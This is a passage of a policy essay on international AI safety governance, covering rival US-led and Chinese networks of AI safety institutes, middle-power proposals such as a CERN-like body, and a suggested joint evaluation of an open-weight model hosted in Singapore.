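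Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who runs an AI institute in Shanghai, said that countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity to assess models, audit their security and set standards. He credited China with helping to fill this gap. Whoever trains those countries' testers will probably shape which models they trust, so shared testing methods matter well beyond the United States and China.

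The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has that expertise. Government testing bodies launched it in November 2024 to share research and improve tests of advanced models, but China was not a founding member. Three months later, at the AI summit in Paris, China presented its own network of AI safety institutes. This looks like a response to the first network, though China also had domestic reasons to organise its researchers.

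The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* rightly argues that no globally acceptable guardrails are possible without China. It overstates the case when it blames American chip policy for blocking an international safety regime. The chip controls made cooperation harder, but China still signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in November 2023, thirteen months after the first sweeping controls.

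MacCarthy and Schonander regret China's exclusion from the network and suggest that the bilateral talks could grow into a similar one, with specialists from many governments in regular contact. They would keep it strictly non-regulatory. This has a better chance than a UN treaty because it would require so little of governments, but for the same reason it could not limit anything.

Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, no longer expects the United States or China to lead and looks instead to Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and other middle powers. They began with the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI. Capri wants them to pool money and oversight in an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and to join as many safety groupings as possible.

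According to Capri's figures, the United States and China accounted for more than 70 percent of the world's AI investment in 2025. Middle powers can set conditions for models sold in their markets, but they can't slow the laboratories that build them. Joining every group will also annoy Washington if it demands loyalty in safety groups as well as supply chains. Washington has less reason to demand it in safety groups, because a government that compares test methods with China doesn't give China any chips.

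A joint test would be an easy way to find out whether Washington objects. The network's members could invite Chinese institutes to run the same evaluation on the same open-weight model and compare results. Nobody would need access to a closed American model, and outsiders could check the work. Singapore would be a natural host because it helped found the network and is on good terms with both governments.
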